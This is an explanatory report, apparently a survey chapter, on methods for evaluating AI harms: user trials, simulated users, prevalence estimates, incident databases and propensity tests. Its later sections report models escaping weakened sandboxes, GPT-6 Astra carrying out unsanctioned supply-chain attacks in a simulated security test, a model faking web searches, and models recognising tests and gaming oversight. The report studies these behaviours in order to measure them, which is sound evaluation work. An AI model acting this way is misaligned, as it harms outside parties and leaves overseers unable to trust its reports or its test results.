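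None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. But the amount of use was not randomized, so this doesn't show that heavy use makes people lonely. People who were already having a bad month may have turned to the chatbot more often.

The lack of a significant effect is also weaker evidence than it sounds. With about 327 people for each way of communicating, the trial could reliably detect differences of roughly 0.2 standard deviations or more, but a smaller effect might still matter across millions of users. More importantly, everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the results can't show whether people would have been better off without one.

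Answering that requires a control group that doesn't use AI. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which 296 first-semester students spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend", or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student reported lower loneliness afterwards, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. With around 100 students in each group, though, the trial may have been too small to detect a moderate difference between the chatbot and the journal.

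Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports on a later, much larger experiment. The research network CESifo followed more than 12,000 French adults for four weeks and found that talking to a chatbot may leave people lonelier. Together, the three trials give little support to the claim that chatbots relieve loneliness. It is less clear whether chatbots cause it, and none of the trials lasted longer than a month.

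### Persuasion

Evaluators can measure the effect of persuasion within minutes, and the most important comparison is with human persuaders. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported only that AI-generated content had matched human-written content in experiments. Four months later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI was more persuasive than every group of people tested. Its four preregistered experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

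In the main experiment, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a text conversation, typically 14 minutes long, with an AI or human persuader, and asked them to rate the position again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral topic, to account for any change in answers caused merely by asking twice.

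The researchers tried hard to find people who could beat the AI. They held a four-round tournament among 1,154 online workers to find the best persuaders. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

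| Human persuaders | Number | Effect compared with neutral chat (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. The benefit of coaching is uncertain because the debaters' own improvement was not statistically significant and the study had no comparison group of returning debaters without coaching.

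The researchers then investigated why the AI was ahead. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to about 51 words per reply and delayed each reply by about 92 seconds, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). An experiment like this can add evidence about causes to a comparison. Here it suggests that the AI won mainly by supplying more information faster. A platform that wanted to reduce the effect could try limiting the length and speed of replies. Because the researchers changed both together, the result doesn't show which matters more.

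Ratings may be a poor guide to what people do, so the last experiment measured real donations to Save the Children. The AI was more than three times as effective at raising money as professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm. However, the canvassers had to type, and someone who is persuasive in person may be much less so in a chat window.

All of the results are for text. In the policy experiments, participants gave their second rating right after the conversation, so the ratings don't show how long a change of mind lasts. The trials measure how far opinions moved, not whether people ended up better informed, so true and false arguments count equally. They are strong evidence about persuasive capability once someone has agreed to a conversation, but a campaign would also have to get voters to start one.

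### Interactive evaluation and simulated users

Trials like these are a form of interactive evaluation, as *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term. An evaluation is interactive if it follows an exchange over several turns or measures how the exchange affects the user. A study in which people rate single replies is therefore static, even though it has human participants. An evaluation in which software plays a user who responds to the model can be interactive.

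They argue that tests of single replies miss two kinds of harm. The first comes from repeating a message that is harmless on its own. There is nothing wrong with a companion chatbot telling a lonely user once that it is always there for them, but hearing this every evening for a year might discourage the user from seeing friends. The second comes from behavior that appears only later in a conversation. Models tend to claim feelings or a relationship with the user after several turns rather than in the opening reply.

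Ibrahim and colleagues ask evaluators to start with a realistic scenario based on what users want from the system and how they work with it. Evaluators then specify which model behavior they expect to affect people, and how. They can measure changes in psychological states such as beliefs and mood, changes in what people do, or the quality of what the person and model produce together. Finally, they decide how to involve people. Live participants allow the most control but are the most expensive, records of real conversations are realistic but rarely allow evaluators to establish causes, and simulated users are cheap.

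Once researchers confirm that a model's behavior has a particular effect on users, later tests can be simpler. For example, the medical trial suggests that chatbots should ask about missing symptoms. Researchers could randomly assign people to a version that does this or one that doesn't. If the first version led to better decisions, developers could check new models by counting the relevant questions they ask. They would have to repeat the trial from time to time, because a model trained to ask more questions might ask useless ones.

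Simulated users are cheaper still, but they can replace real users only if they behave like them. Bean and colleagues tested this by rerunning their medical trial with GPT-4o playing the participant in 300 conversations. They gave it the scenario, told it to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, and had it consult the same three models.

The simulated patients did much better than the real ones, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and choosing the right level of care 57.3% of the time. Their results were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did.

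The simulation also gave little indication of which scenarios people found hard, so it was of limited use even to evaluators willing to accept scores that were too high. For the level of care, the relationship between simulated and real scores was weak. When simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, real participants scored only 2 to 3 points higher on average. For naming conditions, there was no relationship.

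This was one simulator with one set of instructions, and a better one might leave out symptoms or misread advice as people do. But its designers would need data from real people to check this. For now, developers can use simulated users to find obvious faults before a trial, but not to estimate how many people would make the right decision.

### Objections to trials

Trials are slow, and the models they test are often out of date by the time the results appear. Participants took part in the medical trial between August and October 2024, and the paper came out in February 2026. Bean and colleagues call their results a lower bound on what newer models could achieve. But the models were not failing for lack of knowledge. Working alone, they already named a relevant condition about 95% of the time, so a more knowledgeable model could hardly improve on that. A newer model might still ask better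 questions or explain its advice more clearly, but only another trial would show whether it does.

Repeating a trial is quicker than designing one, because the scenarios, scoring rules and analysis already exist. Trials can also be faster than the medical one. The persuasion experiments, for example, included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were only months old when the paper appeared. The model should stay the same throughout a trial, because an unannounced update halfway through would give participants different treatments.

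Another objection is that paid online volunteers are not like real users. Bean and colleagues matched their groups to the UK population on basic demographics, but participants paid £2.25 to imagine a headache have less at stake than people who have one. Random assignment still makes the comparison between the groups fair, but it can't show that the effect would be the same for other people. Hackenburg and colleagues checked this by dividing their participants in 14 ways, such as by politics and knowledge of the issue. The AI's lead varied from 3.3 to 9.0 points across the resulting 49 subgroups and was statistically significant in 45 of them. The direction of that result is therefore unlikely to depend on who volunteered, although the size might. The contrast between medical students and the public shows that evaluators can't assume this of other results.

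The ethical objection is harder to answer. Researchers can't knowingly give participants harmful advice or help them plan an attack. They can instead use a harmless substitute, such as a fictional patient or, for biological weapons, safe laboratory tasks that need similar skills. They can also start with low-risk volunteers and move toward realistic conditions in stages, with stopping rules fixed in advance.

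Before any clinical trial of Glow, a chatbot that coaches people in skills for coping with substance use, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how it responds to risky statements in *Initial Risk Probing and Feasibility Testing of Glow*. The study wasn't randomized. In supervised sessions, 28 people with experience of substance use or HIV risk and six staff from a community health organization put the statements to the chatbot. One statement was that using drugs after someone hurts your feelings seems harmless compared with everything else. The chatbot handled 73% of the 37 exchanges appropriately, but the part that discussed what had led to drug use handled only 44% of its exchanges appropriately. It often sympathized in ways that made drug use seem normal.

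The researchers found these faults without leaving a vulnerable person alone with the chatbot. To do so, they had to exclude anyone who was actively suicidal, had recently overdosed or regularly used the most dangerous drugs. The study therefore can't show how Glow would affect these people, whom a bad reply could harm most.

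## Observation of deployed systems and incident reports

The Glow study screened its participants, but a chatbot on general release doesn't screen its users, so its developer's records include conversations with people in crisis. Developers can use these records to count how often a problem occurs, but the records seldom show what happened to the user afterwards.

### How developers turn conversations into rates

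Prevalence is the share of real use in which something occurs. Developers estimate it by sampling conversations, removing personal data and having a model classify the remaining text. People may then check some of the model's labels.

OpenAI's procedure in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* starts with a uniform random sample of ChatGPT user messages. The sample excludes Enterprise accounts, temporary chats and users who haven't allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. If people prefer temporary chats for sensitive subjects, the sample would undercount those conversations.

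For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gave people free access to OpenAI's models if they agreed to have their conversations published. They collected about a million conversations between April 2023 and May 2024, and used software to remove names, phone numbers and similar details in ten languages. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of user messages as toxic and Detoxify, another automatic classifier, flagged 8.12%, but both tools flagged only 3.73%. The researchers read messages that only one tool had flagged and found that most were toxic. Each tool therefore missed many toxic messages, and a study that used only one would probably have reported too low a rate.

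Chance also matters when a behavior is rare. OpenAI graded about 700,000 replies from GPT-5.4 and found disallowed self-harm content in 3.7 per 100,000, or about 26 replies. If the replies are independent, the 95% interval runs from about 2.4 to 5.4 per 100,000. The rate for GPT-5.2 was 5.0, so the apparent improvement could be due to chance.

Readers also need to know what the developer counted, such as users or conversations. Suppose 1,000 people each have 20 conversations in a week, and two of them each have one conversation about suicide. The topic then comes up for 0.2% of users but in only 0.01% of conversations.

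### Emotional use and mental distress

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, looked for signs of emotional attachment in over 3 million conversations. They used 25 classifiers, in each of which a model answers a question, such as whether the chatbot called the user by a pet name. This produced about 36 million labels. To protect privacy, nobody read the conversations.

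The study focused on heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, meaning anyone who ranked in the top 1,000 by number of voice messages on at least one day. Most of them almost never triggered most of the classifiers. In the top tenth, however, the emotional signs appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations, a pattern that an average across all users would hide.

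Phang and colleagues checked each classifier against only a small set of internal examples, and they present the results as describing groups rather than individual conversations. They also compared the labels with survey answers from about 400 users. People who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often. This is decent evidence that the labels can tell groups apart, but it doesn't show that the rates are accurate.

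Long conversations are especially likely to be flagged by mistake, because in some of the analyses one flagged message was enough to flag the whole conversation. If a classifier wrongly flagged one message in 1,000, it would flag about 10% of conversations with 100 messages. The researchers adjusted for this in a separate analysis.

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an update that the company had developed with more than 170 mental health experts. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* gives the estimates as shares of about 800 million weekly users:

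| Sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Emotional dependence | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

OpenAI calls these figures rough estimates. They can't be added together because the categories overlap. The second row covers people whose conversations include "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent", as quoted in the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*.

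At rates this low, even a very accurate classifier can give a badly wrong total. If it caught every real case but wrongly flagged one in 1,000 other users, a reported rate of 0.15% would mean a true rate of 0.05%, or 400,000 people. If it raised no false alarms but missed half the real cases, the true figure would be 2.4 million.

OpenAI also reported that the update had reduced unsafe responses in conversations about suicide and self-harm by about 65%. Independent clinicians who reviewed difficult test cases found a 52% drop compared with GPT-4o, according to KTNV's *OpenAI says ChatGPT can now better respond to conversations about self harm*. The two figures need not match, because difficult cases aren't typical. Neither shows how common unsafe responses still are, since a 65% reduction could be a drop from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%.

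### Why frequency seldom shows cause

None of the October figures measure whether ChatGPT makes people's distress better or worse. The 0.15% figure could be the same whether the conversations helped, harmed or made no difference.

In the study of emotional use, a simple comparison of voice and text could misleadingly suggest that talking to a chatbot makes people more emotional. In a preliminary sample of 398,707 conversations, most classifiers were triggered 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. But in the four-week trial described earlier, which assigned voice or text at random, the classifiers for the chatbot's own messages were triggered more often in text. Phang and colleagues infer that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice.

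Following the same people over time doesn't fully solve the problem. Some heavy users showed more emotional signs over the months and others showed fewer, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot or events in the users' lives caused the changes.

Comparing the periods before and after an update is more promising, because everyone gets the new model whether or not they want it. However, OpenAI found that typical behavior varied more from week to week under a single model than between one model and the next. Changes to the system's standing instructions may explain part of that variation. A developer that compared only one week before an update with one week after it could therefore easily mistake an ordinary fluctuation for an effect of the new model.

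Outsiders can rarely check these results because the company holds the conversations, chooses the sample and runs the classifiers. It also has good privacy reasons not to publish the raw data. Phang and colleagues released their classifier prompts, so other researchers can test the classifiers on other conversations, but they can't repeat the original count.

### Field tests

A field test studies a system in use under ordinary or near-ordinary conditions. It falls between a controlled trial and passive observation. Evaluators give the system to a limited group of consenting people, who use it for their own purposes. The evaluators also record what happens afterwards, which a developer's logs usually can't show. NIST, the US standards agency, included field testing in its ARIA pilot programme.

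People behave more naturally when they can choose what to do with the system. Phang and colleagues expect that the assigned voices and topics in the ChatGPT trial reduced emotional use, which is usually voluntary.

Evaluators can still randomize who gets the system. For example, a hospital with eight wards could give four of them an AI tool that drafts discharge letters, then compare the number of medication mistakes. It is often more practical to assign whole wards than individual patients, because staff on a ward share their work. But patients on the same ward also share doctors and routines, so their outcomes tend to be alike. With m patients per ward and a correlation of ρ between two patients on the same ward, the test is about as precise as one with this many independent patients:

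total patients / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If each ward has 100 patients and ρ is 0.05, the 800 patients provide about as much information as 134 independent patients. Adding wards would improve precision much more than adding patients to the same wards.

If the hospital wants every ward to have the tool eventually, it can introduce the tool to wards in a random order. Evaluators can then compare each ward with its own earlier results and with the wards still waiting, which helps to separate the tool's effect from seasonal changes. The hospital can also stop the rollout if something goes wrong.

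Field tests are too small to rule out rare harms. If none of the 400 patients on the wards with the tool came to harm, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harm would still be about 0.75%, even if the patients' outcomes were independent. Staff may also check the letters more carefully because they know researchers are watching. The results may not apply to a hospital with fewer staff or a different records system.

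### Weighting test results by real use

As mentioned earlier, Yu and colleagues weight benchmark results by how common each kind of request is in real use. With refusal rates, their formula is:

exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries

They apply this to Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, with shares from WildChat. Two of the four results in their main table don't follow from the formula:

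| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Recomputed exposure per 100,000 queries | Printed exposure per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.05% | 1.1 | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 0.14% | 6.9 | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.806 | 0.79% | 150 | 1,150 |
| Sexual content | 0.848 | 5.93% | 900 | 120 |

The paper's appendix suggests an explanation, because it gives the last two refusal rates the other way round, with 0.848 for violence and 0.806 for sexual content. With those rates, the formula gives 120 for violence and 1,150 for sexual content, so the main table probably swapped the two rows' refusal rates and results. Whichever refusal rates are right, users would encounter sexual content far more often than violence, which is the opposite of what the main table indicates.

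The formula assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as it refuses benchmark prompts. It also assumes that every answer other than a refusal is harmful. The second assumption is doubtful for self-harm, where a supportive answer may be much better than a refusal. The WildChat shares come from OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags sexual or violent content whether or not a model should refuse the request. Many flagged messages may be requests for fiction that some companies allow.

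The shares must also match the product's actual users, and they vary widely between sources. The same tool found sexual content in 0.08% of ShareGPT, another public collection of chatbot conversations. Using that figure would reduce the estimated exposure to sexual content by a factor of 74. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat is not a representative sample and offer the calculation as an illustration, not a precise estimate.

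A weighted result also reflects a product's popularity. Yu and colleagues tested models on mental-health scenarios involving American teenagers. In scenarios about suicide attempts that led to injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. The estimated burden of potential harm was still about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because the researchers put ChatGPT's share of teenage users at 59% and Claude's at 3%. A health agency deciding where to act first might want the weighted figure, but a parent choosing between the two chatbots should look at the failure rates.

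### Incident reports

Incident databases collect accounts of harm, often from news stories or the people affected. These accounts work like case reports in medicine, in which a doctor describes an unusual patient so that others can look for similar cases. For example, one family alleges that ChatGPT guided a teenager to take his own life. Researchers can investigate that kind of conversation even before anyone has established what caused the death, but they can't tell from the allegation how often such conversations happen.

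The number of reports depends on three quantities, and a database usually records none of them:

reports = number of users × rate of harm × share of harms reported

Estimating the rate of harm from incident reports requires knowing how many people use the system and what share of harms they report. Suppose a database contains 30 reports about a chatbot. If the chatbot has a million users and they report a tenth of the harms, 300 people in a million were harmed. If it has ten million users and they report half, the rate is 6 in a million, a fiftieth as high. A sudden rise in reports could mean that the system got worse, that more people used it, or that a news story prompted more people to report harms. Some of the AI incidents reported in 2026 took place during safety evaluations, so they are weak evidence of the rate in ordinary use.

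Such reports can be useful even without a rate, as an example from medicine shows. Weidinger and colleagues describe how VAERS, the US database of adverse events after vaccination, helped reveal that Covid-19 vaccines could cause myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. Health authorities then issued a warning and adjusted the recommended dosage for males aged 12 to 17, the group most affected. Side effects like this are almost impossible to anticipate before release, particularly in groups with few trial participants.

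AI incident reporting lacks some advantages of vaccine safety monitoring. Health authorities know roughly how many vaccine doses people have received, so they can compare the number of reports with that total. They can also check medical records for the reported condition. With a chatbot, usually only the developer knows how many people discussed a subject with it. A person who came to believe something false may never notice, and so never report it. The developer may also have changed the model by the time anyone investigates, whereas a vaccine's formula stays the same for months.

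### Tests built from past conversations

Reports on deployed systems can also improve testing before release. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of MAUDE, a US database of problems with medical devices. Its reports revealed failures linked to patients' race, which led to new guidelines on whom to include in device trials.

Chatbot developers can reuse real conversations more directly. In the replay method mentioned earlier, OpenAI cuts off a past conversation after one of the user's messages and has an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model grades these replies, and the share of bad ones is the forecast for the rate after release. Once the model is released, OpenAI grades its real replies in the same way and compares the two rates.

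*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compares forecasts with actual rates for 20 kinds of bad behavior in three releases. The correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five. The correlation is high partly because some behaviors are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They were better for 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by at least half, but a developer can't know in advance which behaviors will change that much.

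The replays did better at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. They were right about 12 of 13 sizable changes across the three releases (the 92% reported earlier), compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's deliberately challenging prompts. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were ties, in which neither the old model nor the new one failed any of the prompts about extremism. Without those three cases, the replays were right about 9 of 10 changes and the challenging prompts about 7 of 10, a difference too small to be sure that the replays are better.

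The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. OpenAI predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. The company attributes most of its largest errors to differences between the test software and the real product. When it removed that source of error from the comparison, the largest remaining error was a factor of about 2.5.

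OpenAI made the final GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release because it had improved the software. Nobody on the team had looked at the actual rates yet, so this is still a fair test, but these forecasts could not have informed the decision to release.

Replays can also reveal behavior that nobody thought to test for. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and OpenAI later found that an automated search of replayed conversations would have caught it before release. This is only one case, and the behavior was fairly common. Each replay covers a single reply, so it can't show how a user would react to the new model or what they would ask next.

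Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files and online services that may have changed, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore used a second model to simulate what those files and services would return. When the second model had access to the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time and other records, a third model classified the simulation as real 49.5% of the time, where random guessing would give 50%. Without that access, the figure was 11.6%. People might still notice differences that the third model missed.

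Outside researchers can run a weaker version of the test with public data. OpenAI tried this with 100,000 WildChat conversations for each of three models. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat replays correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 64% of the time. WildChat replays may be less accurate for other companies' models, since the dataset consists of conversations with OpenAI's models, but only those companies have the records needed to check this.

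## Tests of model tendencies and evidence from model internals

OpenAI's replays of past conversations show how a new model behaves in situations that users have already created. Some behaviors, such as an agent attacking an outside organization to finish its task, may be too rare to appear in those conversations and too dangerous to wait for. Evaluators can instead build a situation in which such an attack would help the agent, and count how often it attacks.

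### What a model can do and what it will do

In a capability test, evaluators tell the model what to do and check whether it succeeds. An agent that takes over one of AISI's simulated networks is following instructions, so its success doesn't show whether it would attack a network without being asked. A propensity test lets the model choose. Evaluators set a legitimate task, make an unauthorized shortcut available, and record whether the model takes it.

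Anthropic does this with a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and network connections a program can reach. The company deliberately weakens the sandbox and leaves useful resources outside it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives results from more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Two weeks later, Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) covered Siren, an Anthropic evaluation with routine tasks. Both articles report how often the models used resources from outside the sandbox:

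| Model | More than 1,800 scenarios | Siren |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% | 25.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 12.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 series | 3.1% to 5.1% | 0.6% to 1.6% |

Both sets of results show a large improvement in the newest models, but the rates in the first are at least 1.5 times those in the second. The rates depend heavily on the scenarios and scoring, and Exame notes that Siren's rates do not estimate how often the behavior occurs in everyday use. Siren also counts attempts separately from actual misuse, which is useful because a model that tries to get out and fails may have the same tendency as one that succeeds.

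Evaluators can learn more about what causes a behavior by changing the scenario. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly and colleagues, 2026) varied the motivation for the research, the type of activity, the model's autonomy and whether the model faced replacement. If a model misbehaved only when it was about to be replaced, a test without that threat would miss the problem. In Siren, stating the environment's rules reduced attempts to go beyond it, so unclear instructions probably explain some of the behavior.

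### GPT-6 Astra in a simulated security test

In the summer of 2026, several developers and AISI disclosed that agents had attacked real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. AISI designed a propensity test based on these incidents and ran it on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release. It published the results on September 28.

*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the model had to solve a hard security challenge and received a list of permitted targets. Previous attempts had failed, and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Other models simulated the results of everything the model did, so it could not reach any real system.

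The researchers gave a model guidance on what was likely to bring out the behavior and had it write 100 scenarios. They set aside the 10 in which Astra had most often broken the rules in early testing and used the other 90 to measure its behavior more broadly. They ran each scenario five times.

The most serious outcome was a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that the target relies on. The agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project that was not a permitted target. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), this happened in 29.2% of runs with GPT-6 Astra, 6.3% with GPT-5.6 Sol and none with GPT-5.5, which faced fewer scenarios. Some runs ended while the agent was stuck at an earlier stage, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

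AISI switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such activity, so the figures apply to the model rather than the system that customers use. The researchers also chose situations likely to cause trouble, so the 29.2% figure doesn't estimate how often Astra would attack outsiders in ordinary security work.

Clearer instructions made the supply-chain attack much less common. In the 10 scenarios the researchers set aside, Astra went as far as the attack in 26 of 50 runs. After they added a sentence saying that anything not listed was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49.

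Astra also asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs on these scenarios. It always got the same automatic instruction to proceed using its best judgment, which it treated as approval in 44% of runs. The two older models never asked. A person who answered "no" might have prevented some of the attacks, but the test can't show how many.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) nevertheless describes Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as Sol. Both results could be right, because OpenAI's simulation covers a wide range of everyday work, whereas AISI's scenarios focus on one situation that had already led to attacks. A model can behave better on average and worse in that situation, so a developer needs both kinds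 of test.

### Automated behavioral audits

AISI ran the scenarios with a version of Petri, an open-source tool for automated behavioral audits. An auditor model plays the user, the tools and anyone else the tested model deals with, and a judge model then scores the transcript. For the Astra test, the auditor was usually Claude Opus 5, and each run could last 200 turns. The auditor could go back to an earlier point and try a different approach.

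An audit can cover far more situations than human testers could act out, and the auditor can respond to whatever the tested model does. But the audit's results depend on the judge. Souly and colleagues had people review the judges' work and refined the instructions until the scores reflected the researchers' judgment. They don't report how often the judges and reviewers agreed.

That figure would help readers interpret the results. If the judges caught every real attack but also wrongly flagged 5% of the other runs, the true rates would be about 25.5% for Astra and 1.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's rate would then be about 19 times GPT-5.6 Sol's, instead of 5 times.

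AISI's tools also sometimes missed statements in which Astra identified its environment as simulated, because Astra's written reasoning differed from that of earlier models. The researchers got better results by assessing each message separately instead of the whole transcript at once.

### Recognizing a test

Propensity tests are most informative when the model behaves as it would outside a test. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes this less certain. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often.

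Researchers can measure evaluation awareness by asking the model, by searching its written reasoning for remarks about being tested, or by examining its internal activity. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) used the first method in *EvalDetectBench*. They collected 746 transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and had 12 models classify them by answering up to five questions about each. A transcript's score is the share of answers that point to an evaluation.

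Each model's result is an AUROC, the probability that a random evaluation transcript scores higher than a random transcript of real use, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the commercial models, the newest from each company did best.

These numbers depend on the choice of questions and transcripts. Using the same questions for every model lowered some results by up to 0.08. All the models tended to classify Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts as more like real use than those of other models. A model that can identify a test when asked might not have considered that it was being tested while doing the task.

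Searching the written reasoning avoids that problem but misses any recognition that the model doesn't put into words. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite AISI's results for two Claude models:

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies the evaluation when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentions being evaluated without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |

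A developer who tracked only spontaneous mentions would have concluded that evaluation awareness had fallen. The rate of such mentions can also change greatly during training. Li and colleagues note that it rose from 20% to 80% as Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often said they suspected a test than any other recent Claude model did.

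### Acting on that recognition

A model can recognize a test and still behave as it otherwise would. OpenAI uses "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about how it will be graded or monitored, and "oversight gaming" for cases where the model also acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result.

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it otherwise would because it expects someone to check its work, or worse because it thinks its actions have no real consequences. Astra sometimes justified an attack by saying that the target was simulated. It raised this possibility more often than the older models did, which may explain part of the difference in attack rates.

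But a model's stated reason may not be the cause of its behavior. Astra also attacked targets that it had earlier described as probably real. In one case, its stated reasoning was that a string of characters must be fake because it had 63 characters, but the string had 64. Souly and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the increase is due to simulation awareness, though they note that the attacks broke the task's rules whether or not the targets were real.

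To test whether remarks about evaluation affect a model's behavior, researchers can add them to its reasoning or remove them. Donnelly and colleagues report that the results so far conflict. Schoen and colleagues (2025) changed the rate of covert actions this way, while Knecht and colleagues (2026) found at most small effects on the answers of open models. Researchers therefore can't use one model's results to correct another's.

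A simple calculation shows how large the error could be. Suppose that a model never misbehaves when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes a share a of the tests, then:

rate when it does not recognize the test = measured rate / (1 − a)

A measured rate of 3% would mean 5% in unrecognized tests if the model recognized 40% of all tests, and 30% if it recognized 90%. This assumes the recognized scenarios were otherwise no more likely to cause misbehavior than the rest. If the model tended to recognize the scenarios most likely to cause misbehavior, the true rate would be higher.

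### Reading and changing internal activity

Interpretability tools might detect recognition that a model doesn't mention. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe looks for a pattern in them that corresponds to a concept. Researchers can build one by collecting activations from prompts that describe a test and from prompts that describe real use, then subtracting the averages:

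w = average activation for tests − average activation for real use

Researchers score a new activation h by multiplying each of its numbers by the corresponding number in the vector w and adding up the results. A higher score means h looks more like the activations from tests. Other tools try to describe an activation's content in words. The Jacobian Lens estimates which words an activation makes more likely, and an activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

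A probe may pick up something that has no influence on the model's behavior. To check this, researchers can add a multiple of w to the activations while the model is working, which they call steering:

new activation = h + c × w

A positive c pushes the model toward treating the situation as a test, and a negative c pushes it away. If the model's behavior changes, the pattern probably affects that behavior. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six open models and found that what they represented internally, what they said and how they responded to steering did not vary together. In the Olmo models, awareness grew during early fine-tuning and then stayed stable, but the effects of steering kept growing at every later stage of training.

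Anthropic combined interpretability with automated audits for Claude Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the method from the model's system card, the developer's report of its tests. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects the model's awareness of the test to a specific choice it made. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

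This is more informative than counting remarks about tests, because it can detect unspoken awareness and addresses whether that awareness affected a choice. But cheema fairly objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about how large the effect was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse. A developer could rerun the audits while suppressing the internal representation of being tested, then report how much the rate of misbehavior changed. Anthropic has done similar experiments on earlier models, according to Li and colleagues.

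### Testing the tools on a planted behavior

Researchers usually can't check whether a probe is right, because they don't know which prompts a model has internally recognized as tests. Donnelly and colleagues tried to solve this by training a model to signal when it recognized a test. They trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add the symbol "§" to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training removed most of the model's explicit remarks about evaluation, so the symbol became the main sign of recognition.

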